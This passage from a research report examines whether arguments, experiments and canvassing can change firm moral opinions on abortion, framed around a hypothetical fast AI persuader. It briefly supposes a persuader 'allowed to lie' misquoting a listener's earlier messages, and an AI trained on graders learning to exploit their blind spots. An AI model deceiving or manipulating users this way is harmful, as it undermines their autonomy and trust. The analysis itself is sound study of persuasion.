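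2. A being with none of the five traits is not a person.
3. A fetus has none of them.
4. So a fetus does not have full moral rights, and a woman's right to end an unwanted pregnancy overrides any weaker claim it has.

Warren qualifies step 3. She accepts that a fetus of seven or eight months can apparently feel pain and may be dimly conscious, but thinks this gives it no more right to life than a newborn guppy. The fetus will probably become a person, but she holds that the rights of actual people always outweigh those of potential ones.

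Newborns are the main difficulty for this argument, because they cannot reason or hold a conversation either. In a 1982 postscript, Warren accepts that killing a newborn is not murder on her account. She still thinks it is almost always wrong in a society like hers, partly because newborns are so close to being persons and partly because other people want to adopt them or would pay for their care. To many people the second reason seems to be the wrong kind, since it makes a baby's safety depend partly on what adults want. They can reject step 1 and say that babies have a full right to life whether or not they are persons, and then ask why a fetus does not.

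An opponent can also reject step 2 and hold that every living human is a person. Warren finds the step so obvious that she writes of opponents of abortion who might reject her criteria, "I do not know what further arguments would convince them."

### The loss of a future

In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) tries to argue without relying on the idea of a person. He begins with people everyone agrees it is wrong to kill, such as his readers, and asks what makes killing them wrong.

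1. Killing an adult is wrong mainly because it takes away the victim's future, with all its experiences, projects and enjoyments.
2. So it is seriously wrong to take such a future from any being, unless there is an extremely strong reason to do so.
3. A typical fetus has such a future.
4. So abortion is seriously wrong, except in rare cases.

The argument doesn't rely on religion, and it easily explains why killing babies is wrong. In *Abortion, Persons, and Futures of Value*, Wilson describes it as a demand for consistency. The man already thinks killing adults is wrong, and the persuader would ask him to apply the same reason to fetuses.

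He can stop at step 3. *The Value of Unrealized Possibilities* (Taylor, 2009) reports an objection from the philosopher Peter McInerney, who argues that a sentient adult has a stronger relation to his future than a fetus has, so a fetus doesn't truly have a future like ours. An adult's plans and memories connect him to the person he will be next year, and an early fetus has neither.

Marquis considers a similar view, that killing is wrong because it cuts short a life of experiences already under way. He admits that it seems as plausible as his own at first, but he thinks the value of future experiences is what matters. For example, it is wrong to kill a man in a coma who will recover, even though he is experiencing nothing now. The man at the keyboard can answer that the patient has a life to return to and a fetus does not.

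He can also accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Marquis acknowledges that he assumes, without argument, that the morality of abortion depends on whether a fetus is the sort of being it is seriously wrong to kill. Thomson disputes this assumption. Her violinist has a valuable future too, but she thinks you may still unplug yourself from him.

### Which premises information could move

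The premises in these arguments are of different kinds, and a persuader needs different material to change each.

| Kind of premise | Examples | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | When a fetus can feel pain; what a ban does to women's health | Measurements and studies |
| Conceptual | What a person is; what a right to life includes | Distinctions and imagined cases |
| Moral | Whether only persons have full rights; whether risking pregnancy creates a duty to the fetus | Other moral beliefs the listener already holds |

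New information bears directly only on the empirical premises, and all three papers depend on them surprisingly little. If researchers proved that a fetus feels pain at ten weeks, Thomson's argument would be unaffected, because she has already granted that the fetus is a person. Warren would have to redescribe the early fetus but could still compare it to a fish. Marquis's argument doesn't depend on fetal pain, so proof that a fetus feels none would not affect it either. A persuader who knows the science would find it unusually easy to change the mind of a woman whose opposition rests entirely on fetal pain.

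Facts matter more to people with intermediate views. *The Moral Permissibility of Abortion* defends early abortion while holding that early human life deserves special respect, and it treats later abortion as much more complicated. Someone who thinks this way might well move the line between early and later abortion after learning more about fetal development.

Facts can also change opinions about the law. Warren notes that defenders of legal abortion often cite the deaths that illegal abortions cause. She thinks this argument fails against people who regard abortion as murder, since murder is wrong whatever the consequences of prohibiting it. That seems a little too strong, because the woman might learn that a ban does more harm than good and stop supporting it without changing her moral view.

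For the other premises, the persuader has to rely on cases and distinctions. The violinist case, for example, may bring two of the woman's beliefs about the right to life into conflict, but she still has to decide which to give up.

### Two ways to become consistent

Suppose the woman tells the persuader that a fetus has the same right to life as a child, but that she would allow abortion after rape. The persuader asks whether a five-year-old conceived in rape has less right to life than her classmates. The woman says of course not. The persuader then asks why the way a fetus was conceived should affect its right to life. The question is meant to lead her to conclude that a fetus has a weaker right than a child, but she thinks about it overnight and decides instead that she was wrong to make an exception for rape. Her beliefs are now consistent, and she opposes abortion more than she did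 before.

The man says that abortion is acceptable at any stage because a fetus cannot reason and has no sense of itself, and that killing a newborn is murder. The persuader points out that a newborn cannot reason either and has hardly more sense of itself than it had a week earlier. It is trying to get him to conclude that the fetus deserves the same protection as the newborn. He decides instead that killing a newborn, though terrible, is not strictly murder. Warren took much the same position in her postscript.

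Each could also have kept both beliefs by drawing a distinction. The woman could have said that a duty to the fetus comes from consenting to sex, so there is no such duty after rape. The man could have said that once a baby is born, other people can look after it, so protecting it no longer requires the use of anyone's body.

A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. It shows that a person cannot consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, but it leaves open which of these beliefs she should change. Probabilities make this more exact. Call a person's doubt about a claim 100% minus her confidence in it. If some premises together imply a conclusion, her beliefs are consistent only if

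doubt about the conclusion ≤ sum of her doubts about the premises

Suppose the woman is 90% sure of each of three premises but only 5% sure of the conclusion they imply. Her doubts about the premises add up to 30%, but her doubt about the conclusion is 95%, a gap of 65 percentage points. She can close it by raising her confidence in the conclusion from 5% to 70%, lowering her confidence in the premises by a total of 65 points, or doing some of each. The inequality gives her no reason to choose one of these over another.

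A person with a firm opinion is very sure of it and may lose friends if she gives it up, but she loses nothing by doubting a premise about violinists. It would therefore be unsurprising if she gave up the premise instead, though only experiments with counterexamples can show how often people do this. Doing so isn't obviously irrational, since it makes sense to keep the beliefs one is surest of.

The persuader's best response is to look for premises that she holds even more firmly than her opinion, and to get her to agree to them before she sees what they imply. But she can withdraw her agreement once she sees the implication.

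She can also find another argument for the same opinion. Marquis describes the debate as a standoff in which each side's principle has awkward consequences. If it is always wrong to take human life, it seems wrong to destroy a culture of living human cancer cells. If killing is wrong only when the victim is a rational agent, the principle doesn't explain why it is wrong to kill babies. He observes that people tend to treat the problems with their own principle as temporary and those with their opponents' as fatal.

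The persuader could expose either problem in a few minutes. But an opponent of abortion who stops believing that all human life is sacred can turn to Marquis's argument about futures, and a defender of abortion who gives up the argument from personhood can turn to Thomson's. To convert them, the persuader would have to defeat every argument they might fall back on, including some they have not yet heard.

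### What philosophers think

Many professional philosophers have had far longer than ten hours to consider these arguments. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* (2020) asked them whether first-trimester abortion is permissible with "no special circumstances". Of the roughly 1,120 philosophers who gave an answer, 81.7% accepted or leaned towards "permissible" and 13.1% "impermissible". These figures exclude people who skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough.

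About one philosopher in eight disagrees with the large majority on a question they say they understand. This counts against the idea that everyone who understands the arguments will reach the same conclusion.

It is much harder to say whether the arguments produced the majority. Nobody recorded what these philosophers thought before they studied philosophy, and there is no comparison group of similar people who never studied it. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and more than half of those who did worked in the United States. About two-thirds were atheists or leaned towards atheism. People who were already secular and in favour of legal abortion may have been more likely to become philosophers.

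Philosophers who believed in God were much less likely to think abortion permissible. The correlation was −0.65, one of the strongest in the survey, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. Marquis's argument needs no religious premise, but philosophers who believe in God may still find it easier to accept because it supports what they already thought, and atheists may be quicker to find fault with it. Unlike a survey, experiments that randomly assign students to ethics lessons can separate the effect of teaching from these differences in background.

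Among philosophers who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, most net shifts on the repeated questions were below two percentage points. However, the 2009 survey had no question about abortion, and individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

### No agreed test of a correct answer

Moral arguments can be tested only in part. Anyone can check the facts, make sure that no word changes its meaning halfway through, and see whether the conclusion follows. Tests in mathematics and medicine are more decisive, since someone can in principle point to the faulty step in a wrong proof, and a good trial will usually show that a drug doesn't work if it doesn't.

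These tests eliminate many bad arguments, but they don't settle the dispute between Warren and Marquis. As Marquis says, each side's basic description of the fetus seems true: it has a human genetic code, and it is not a rational agent. Each argument's conclusion also follows from its premises. But they can't both be right, since Warren thinks abortion should be legal at every stage because it wrongs no person, and Marquis thinks abortion is nearly always as wrong as killing an adult.

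Philosophers then usually ask which theory fits our intuitions about particular cases. Marquis judges his own account partly this way. But people's intuitions differ, and a persuader can influence those intuitions by choosing which cases to present and in what order.

Even professional philosophers are open to this. The 2020 survey asked them whether one should divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and whether one should push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share who would divert the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on which case they saw first. But out of 9,900 comparisons between questions, only one other passed the same strict statistical threshold.

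Asking experts to grade moral arguments doesn't solve the problem either. If a company trained an AI on philosophers' grades, the AI would learn to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, including some with mistakes that philosophers tend to miss.

Moral questions may still have correct answers. In the same survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and 26% favoured the opposite view. But if the woman cannot answer the fast persuader's argument, she cannot reliably tell whether it is right or contains a mistake she is not clever enough to find. She could ask an expert to check a mathematical argument, but experts disagree about abortion, and she might reasonably put more trust in those who share her other moral beliefs.

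## Laboratory experiments on how moral opinions resist or change

A person who cannot tell whether a clever moral argument is sound may ignore it. Psychologists have tested how people respond by presenting moral cases to students and other volunteers, arguing with them and recording whether their answers changed. Few of these experiments concern abortion, but they let researchers control which arguments people hear, which the PhilPapers survey of philosophers did not.

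### Running out of reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that people make moral judgements mostly by intuition. In his social intuitionist model, someone who hears about an act feels at once that it is wrong and only then looks for reasons to support that judgement. Private reasoning occasionally overrides a weak intuition. Persuasion is still possible because what other people say can trigger a new intuition, but an argument would change someone's firm opinion on abortion only if it made them feel differently about it.

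Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In 2000, Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy told the story to 31 students at the University of Virginia, and an interviewer challenged their objections, mainly by pointing out that nobody had come to harm. Many students ended up saying they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, which means holding on to a moral judgement without supporting reasons.

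At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Haidt took this as a sign that reasons have little influence, since most students stuck to their verdict. But on balance, about 15% of those who had objected switched during a short interview, or roughly four students. Without a control group, it is hard to know whether they had changed their minds or just wanted the interview to end.

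Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubt that the students lacked reasons. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20). A student who expects the siblings to suffer has a good reason to object, even if the interviewer has told her to assume they won't.

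The team then ran a version of Haidt's interview with 28 students, 21 of whom objected to what the siblings did. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. They did withdraw most of their reasons, with the average number falling from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the option of having no strong reason but just feeling that it was wrong. But when the interviewer asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, who all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as though harm were impossible.

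The students' beliefs hardly changed, although the interviewer had changed what they were willing to say. The fast persuader could easily make the same mistake. By answering every objection within a second, it might silence the woman in a few minutes without changing her opinion of abortion. It would do better to find out which of its claims she doesn't believe.

The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite an experiment in which Haidt and Bjorklund had people discuss such cases while doing a task that used some of their working memory. This made people more dumbfounded, or less able to give reasons for their judgements, but it did not change those judgements or make people easier to persuade. If long messages tax a listener's attention in a similar way, they would make her less able to defend her opinion without making her more likely to change it.

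In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who condemned the siblings' act without having a reason. Among 53 students, only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are never wrong, and only four of these had condemned it. When an interviewer went over their answers with these four, one woman dropped her objection to the act, and the other kept hers but gave up the principle that harmless acts are never wrong. One man explained that he had only meant that society disapproves. The other man admitted the contradiction but changed none of his answers, which made him the only dumbfounded student of the 53.

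The two women started with the same contradiction and resolved it in opposite ways. Similarly, the woman at the keyboard could respond to a valid argument by rejecting the conclusion or a premise. Four people are far too few to estimate how often each response happens.

### When the opinion is a moral conviction

Few students have ever had to defend a view about sibling incest, and their friendships don't depend on it. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues study opinions that matter more to people. They ask people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, then test how firmly they hold it under pressure. In one experiment, they led students who opposed torture to think that the rest of their group supported it. The stronger a student's moral conviction, the less likely they were to go along with the group.

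Researchers cannot assign moral conviction at random, so something that often accompanies it, such as knowing more about the subject, might explain part of the resistance to majority pressure. Such pressure also differs from argument, because it gives people a reason to fit in but little information about torture. The fast persuader is a single stranger, so it could only cite a majority, for example through opinion polls. This evidence suggests that polls would have the least influence on people with strong moral convictions, whom it most needs to convert.

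Offers of money can increase opposition to a compromise. Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for material goods. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) described hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians that required each group to give up something many of its members held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among people who did hold it sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased support for violent opposition. Adding a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up one of its own sacred claims, reduced that support.

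The thought experiment rules out payment, but some arguments sound like offers of payment. If the persuader told the woman that legal abortion would save her state money, she might hear a proposal to put a price on a child's life. The peace experiments didn't test arguments like this, so it is only a guess that they would have the same effect as offers of payment. Symbolic concessions would also be hard for the persuader to use, since it does not speak for the people she sees as her opponents. It could still grant that the death of a fetus is a real loss, if it believes that.

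People may also keep an opinion because they benefit from holding it. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, reviews psychological work on the benefits of political beliefs, including ties to other people, self-esteem and an excuse not to rethink everything. He warns that many findings in this field have failed to replicate, but cites a large recent replication that found a "robust effect" of social identity on how well people evaluate evidence.

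Marshall argues that it is insensitive to ignore what a belief does for someone, uncivil to bring it up, and manipulative to work on it without saying so. He expects people to resent all three. For example, if the persuader tells the man that he defends abortion because his friends do, the man may well end the conversation, even though the explanation may well be partly true.

### Changing a principle and mistaking a view

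Stanley and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to decide what someone should do in a moral dilemma, then gave them reasons for and against their choice. The reasons against it rarely changed their decision.

People may give up general principles more easily than judgments about particular cases. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. They presented a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks acting on that principle would be wrong. Participants became less confident in the principle instead of keeping it and accepting its unpleasant implication, and the change persisted for several hours.

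This is encouraging for a persuader who argues with examples. If the woman opposes abortion because of a principle, such as that one must never let an innocent person die, Thomson's violinist might weaken that principle in the same way. But her view of abortion may be more like the participants' verdict on the dilemma, which they kept while adjusting their principle to fit it. She might qualify the principle and still think abortion is as wrong as she did before.

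A Swedish experiment makes moral opinions look much less stable. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been swapped for another. According to Corbyn, in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, 160 volunteers completed a two-page survey, rating how far they agreed with 12 statements about general moral principles or issues in the news. When they turned the page, a hidden slip of paper carrying some of the statements came away, revealing statements with the opposite meaning beside the ratings they had already given. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers.

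The experimenters reversed two statements for each participant, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. This fits Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer rather well, since people defended a position because they believed it was theirs.

It is less clear that anyone's opinion changed. Some people may have misread a statement the first time, or assumed that they had, and Hall and colleagues recorded what participants said moments after the trick. Only the version of the persuader that is allowed to lie could try something similar, by misquoting the woman's earlier messages to her, and she could scroll up and check. She would probably also notice a form that had her supporting abortion, because she remembers opposing it for twenty years.

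### Whether counter-arguments backfire

For some years, many people believed in what psychologists call the backfire effect, in which arguing against someone's firm opinion makes them hold it more firmly. An influential experiment by Nyhan and Reifler (2010) found that conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. If this were typical, a persuader with unlimited arguments could harm its cause more by using more of them.

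Corrections do not usually seem to backfire. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose divisive issues, where backfire seemed most likely, and found none. However, these were corrections of facts, and a person could accept that a statistic about abortion clinics is wrong without thinking any better of the clinics.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock reached a similar conclusion about persuasive information on policy questions in a 2022 book. People on opposite sides tended to move in the same direction when they read the same material. Marshall considers this perhaps the most successful recent attempt to show that information can rationally change political views on all sides. He adds that the changes were slight and that the experiments carefully avoided cues about group identity.

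A person can change their opinion only slightly without being stubborn. One of the modest considerations from the probability model, with a likelihood ratio of 1.34, moves an undecided listener from 50% to 57%. It moves the woman, who starts at 5%, to just under 7%, although she weighs it in the same way. Marshall notes that Coppock makes this point himself.

If backfire is rare, a persuader loses little when an argument fails, which helps one that can produce many arguments. However, an average can still hide individuals whose opinions moved in the opposite direction. People usually attribute backfire to the listener feeling attacked, but an argument can also harden an opinion because the listener follows its reasoning, as when the woman dropped her exception for rape.

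### Time to think

However fast the persuader replies, the listener still needs time to consider what it says. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether such time matters, using a story about incest between two siblings, Julie and Mark. They gave 142 people from a Harvard volunteer pool either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings' act was acceptable. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which were not a concern here because the siblings used contraception. The weak one was that the act added to the amount of love in the world. Some people rated the act immediately, and others had to wait two minutes first.

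The strong argument worked better than the weak one, but only among people who had to wait. The effect was small. The combination of argument strength and waiting time explained about 4% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors. Still, it suggested that moral arguments can influence people who stop to think, even on a subject that provokes disgust.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have not found this. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, ran it with 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno. They had planned a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. The students rated the siblings' act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with these averages:

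| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to reflect | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes to reflect | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument's advantage was almost identical in both rows, equivalent to about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and small enough to be due to chance. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports this experiment and a larger one on 717 students. In the larger one, the strong argument did slightly better than the weak one, and time to reflect again made no difference to its advantage.

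Herec and colleagues suspect that the original result depended on who took part. Their own students disapproved of the siblings' act considerably more than the Harvard volunteers had, with 65% choosing one of the two lowest ratings, and may have started with firmer opinions. Royzman's interviews suggest another possibility, that readers did not believe the siblings would escape unharmed. An argument that deals only with birth defects does not address that doubt, however long someone thinks about the argument.

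People given two minutes of silence also may not spend them thinking about the argument. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which researchers told some participants to think about their reasons before judging a dilemma. This made them more sensitive to moral norms, regardless of how long they took, although the difference did not appear in the third experiment. If the effect is real, what people think about matters more than how long they pause, and someone left alone with her reasons against abortion may only rehearse them.

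Paxton's team also reported that people became more utilitarian after solving trick questions that encourage reflection. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications of the team's paper and describes one, which did not reproduce this effect.

If Paxton and his colleagues were right that a good argument needs two minutes to sink in, the persuader would have to cut its text by half to allow that time in a typical conversation. In the AI experiments from 2026, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and reading took up about 7.4 of them. Two minutes of thought after each of the six replies would add 12 more, for a total of over 19 minutes even if the listener typed nothing. With three replies of the same length, reading and thinking would take just under ten minutes, leaving her about four for her own messages.

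A persuader that thinks a thousand times faster than its listener could do about 33 hours of planning during a two-minute pause. It could end a message with a question about the point the listener finds hardest to accept, so that they spend the pause thinking about it. But it would have to let them finish, because sending another message after ten seconds would interrupt the thinking that might have persuaded them.

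If the replications are right instead, a pause makes no difference and a strong argument is hardly more persuasive than a weak one. That would be a problem for a persuader that relies mainly on the quality of its arguments. However, the two arguments in these experiments may differ much less from each other than either does from the best argument for a particular reader. Every participant in a group read the same text, and nobody first asked them why they objected to incest.

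Replying faster does not help under either interpretation. If the persuader has any advantage here, it comes from choosing its arguments well and giving the listener time to answer them.

### Invented cases and student volunteers

Most of these results come from students: 31 in Virginia, 105 in the three studies by Royzman and colleagues, and more than a thousand in the Czech replications. Most also concern an invented case that participants had rarely, if ever, discussed. Such opinions are presumably easier to change than the woman's opinion of abortion, because a student who has just heard of Julie and Mark has no practised answers and nothing to lose by changing their mind. Yet none of Royzman's 19 students changed sides. Incest may be an unusually hard case, though, because nearly everyone around the students condemns it, while many people around the woman and the man disagree about abortion.

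The peace-deal experiments come closest to testing the firmly held moral opinions this report is about. The settlers and refugees had their homes and history at stake, and the researchers found that changing the terms of a deal could strengthen or weaken opposition to it. But they didn't try to talk anyone out of a sacred value.

The experiments also tracked opinions for only a short time. Horne, Powell and Hummel observed a change that persisted for several hours, and most of the other experiments recorded people's answers within minutes of the argument. A change of opinion on abortion would have to last for months, through conversations with friends who still hold the old view.

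These experiments are least informative about how much the best possible persuader could change moral opinions, because they usually used a paragraph of text or an interviewer with a script. Royzman's interviewer recited the same statement to all 19 students and learned only afterwards that they had not believed it. A persuader that first asked the students what they doubted could have argued about what would happen to Julie and Mark's relationship, the point most of them doubted.

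## Field experiments with human persuaders

Door-to-door canvassers can ask people what they doubt before trying to persuade them. Field experiments with canvassers also follow ordinary voters for weeks or months, and they cover questions on which many of those voters already had long-standing opinions.

Most canvassing achieves very little. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) drew on 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Deep canvassing has done better in some trials. The canvasser has a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter, listens to the voter's experiences and tells a personal story in return.

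### A fabricated result and a real trial

In 2008, 52% of California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage. Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center sent canvassers into the neighbourhoods where his side had lost most heavily, to ask people why they had voted for the ban. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, the canvassers had thousands of conversations and found that none of their ideas about how to persuade people worked. Opinions eventually seemed to shift when canvassers told personal stories and asked voters to do the same.

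In late 2014, the graduate student Michael LaCour and the political scientist Donald Green reported in *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser produced a large change in opinion on same-sex marriage that lasted at least nine months. The study looked like proof that conversation could change firmly held moral opinions, and gay rights campaigners around the world used it as a template.

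David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to repeat the study and could not. With a colleague, they found that the starting opinions LaCour had reported matched those in an existing national survey, and that the later changes fitted a bell curve far too neatly. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that LaCour admitted falsifying some details of the study, including how he had collected data. According to PBS, he denied the wider accusations but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* withdrew the paper on 28 May 2015.

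Broockman and Kalla (2016) then published a real trial of the method, on attitudes to transgender people in Miami. They wrote to 68,378 registered voters, inviting them to take what looked like an unrelated online survey, and 1,825 did. The researchers randomly assigned half of the respondents to a conversation about transgender people and the other half to one about recycling, so that they could compare people who answered the door in each group. Canvassers reached 501 people across the two groups.

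The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. The canvasser asked for the voter's views, showed a video with arguments from both sides, and invited the voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different. The canvasser then suggested that this experience might resemble what transgender people go through, and asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

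The conversation made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale for how favourably someone feels about a group. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by an average of 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months among both Democrats and Republicans, and canvassers did not need to be transgender to produce it.

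The Assembly describes this as one voter in ten changing their attitudes, but everyone may instead have warmed a little. A feeling about a group of people is also different from an opinion about what the law should be, which the researchers measured separately. They asked about a local law against discrimination, on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Time after the conversation | People surveyed | Extra support for the law | As a share of the whole scale |
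|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 429 | none | none |
| 3 weeks | 399 | none | none |
| 6 weeks | 401 | 0.36 points | 6 pp |
| 6 weeks, just after a hostile advertisement | 401 | 0.40 points | 7 pp |
| 3 months | 385 | 0.30 points | 5 pp |

From the sixth week, the survey explained what "transgender" meant. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group had not known the word, and they registered this suspicion before running the survey. This change makes the early and late results hard to compare. The estimates are also imprecise because the sample was small. The data are compatible with an effect at six weeks anywhere from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

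Still, an effect of 5 percentage points after three months is impressive for a ten-minute conversation with a stranger. The hostile advertisement reduced support in both groups, but its effect had disappeared by three months, while the conversation's effect remained. The main reason to be cautious about applying this result to firm opinions is that the conversations were about transgender people. Some voters didn't know what "transgender" meant, whereas almost all would have known what abortion is. Broockman and Kalla themselves say that attitudes to transgender people may be less entrenched than attitudes to other groups.

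### Stories and arguments

The Miami trial could not separate the effects of different parts of the conversation. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers only gave arguments about immigration, while others gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the voter without judging them. Arguments alone had no measurable effect, but the combination improved attitudes for at least four months, though only by 0.08 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 30 points on a 100-point scale, that is 2.4 points.

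This suggests that a persuader who relies mainly on reasoning would struggle. But the canvassers had only a few minutes and gave everybody the same ordinary campaign arguments. The result shows that such arguments do little at the door and leaves open what an argument built around one listener's own beliefs could do.

It is also unclear whose story matters. When Fleischer's team telephoned voters six to nine months after their conversations, the voters remembered that the canvassers had been nice and what they themselves had said, but they had forgotten Fleischer's story. This suggests that people persuade themselves by talking, which would fit the idea that an opinion lasts only if people think actively about the subject.

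But when Kalla and Broockman compared several of the ingredients in a later paper, published in 2023, they found the most support for hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. Kalla told The Assembly that the canvasser's story is the most important one, and that whether the story is good matters much more than who the canvasser is. The two findings are compatible, since people can forget a story after it has changed how they feel about an issue.

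### One conversation about abortion

KFF Health News' *Abortion Rights Advocates Try to Change Opinions With Deeply Personal Conversations* follows Sarah Mahoney, a volunteer for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights. In Windham, Maine, Mahoney stops Kerry Kelchner, who is out for a walk.

1. Mahoney asks Kelchner to rate her view of access to abortion from 0 to 10, where 10 means that anyone should be able to have an abortion for any reason. Kelchner says 7.
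2. Mahoney asks what shaped that view and whether Kelchner knows anyone who has had an abortion. Kelchner says that her mother did, because her parents were young and not ready for another baby.
3. Mahoney says that she had an abortion herself in her early twenties. She wanted a family, but was in no way ready for one.
4. She remarks that they see unplanned pregnancy in much the same way and asks for the rating again. It is still about 7.
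5. She asks when a woman should not have the right to an abortion. Kelchner thinks about it and cannot name a case.
6. Mahoney asks whether that makes her a 10, and Kelchner agrees that it does.

Kelchner did not change her rating after the exchange of stories. She changed it after a question showed her that it didn't match her beliefs, an approach closer to what a philosopher would do than to what deep canvassing is known for. The stories may have made her willing to consider the question, but a single conversation is not enough to establish that.

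Mahoney also suggested the new number. The students in Royzman's interviews withdrew their reasons under similar pressure but kept their beliefs, and no one reports asking Kelchner again a month later. In any case, Kelchner started on Mahoney's side of the scale, so she did not switch sides.

Later that day Mahoney met a man called Chris, who rated himself 4 and opposed abortion except after sexual assault. He had become a father at 15. When Mahoney asked about his daughter, now a teenager, he said that if she became pregnant he might not try to change her mind, because the decision would be hers. At the end he still rated himself 4. He may have seen no conflict, because someone can think abortion is wrong and want the law to restrict it, but still doubt that he should overrule his own daughter.

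### Trials on abortion

In 2015, the Los Angeles LGBT Center's canvassers tried their method on abortion in parts of Los Angeles County that had voted against wider access to it (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017, *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*). The canvasser asked the voter's opinion on abortion and showed a video of a woman describing her own. The two then exchanged stories about unplanned pregnancy, learning about sex or being judged in relationships, and discussed what those experiences implied for abortion policy. As in Miami, the conversations took about ten minutes, and a comparison group talked about recycling.

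Canvassers reached 699 people across the two groups. One week later 566 of them answered a survey, and five weeks later 555 did. The questions covered the law, such as whether a woman should be able to have an abortion because her family cannot afford another child, and stigma, such as whether women who have had abortions should be ashamed.

The conversations had no measurable effect. The estimated effect on all questions combined was −0.01 standard deviations after one week and −0.02 after five. Broockman and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an average gain of more than about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 1.5 percentage points if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. An organisation that supports abortion rights paid for the study, so nobody involved had an obvious reason to want this result.

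Opinions on abortion were also very stable. People's answers before the canvass, along with traits such as party and religion, accounted for 81% of the variation in their answers one and five weeks later.

The method had worked in Miami but failed here, with canvassers from the same organisation. One possible reason is that most adults have heard stories and arguments about abortion for years. Another is that the Miami conversations tried to reduce dislike of a group, and a sympathetic story about a member of that group is directly relevant to that dislike. People can oppose abortion without disliking women who have had one. If the woman in the thought experiment objects because she thinks a fetus has a right to life, she can feel for the person telling the story and keep her objection, because the story is not about the fetus. The trial was not designed to distinguish these explanations,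 and a poor script could also account for the result.

In 2018, Planned Parenthood's canvassers in Maine tried a different script that added moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the listener already holds. The canvassers listened for the values each voter brought up and tailored their appeal to those values. They might tell someone who had mentioned fairness, for example, that women who have abortions deserve fair treatment and that others shouldn't prejudge their decision.

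*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) describes a trial with 52 canvassers and 1,034 voters. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, such as writing to Congress, but the paper reports only "some evidence" that they changed views on policy. The Assembly calls the trial inconclusive on both policy views and stigma.

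When canvassing makes people more interested in acting on an issue, the increase can come entirely from those who already agreed with the canvasser. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that their senator did not. Kalla and Broockman report that the mailing changed how these voters voted in the Senate race. It did this by informing them of the senator's position, without changing their own opinion of abortion.

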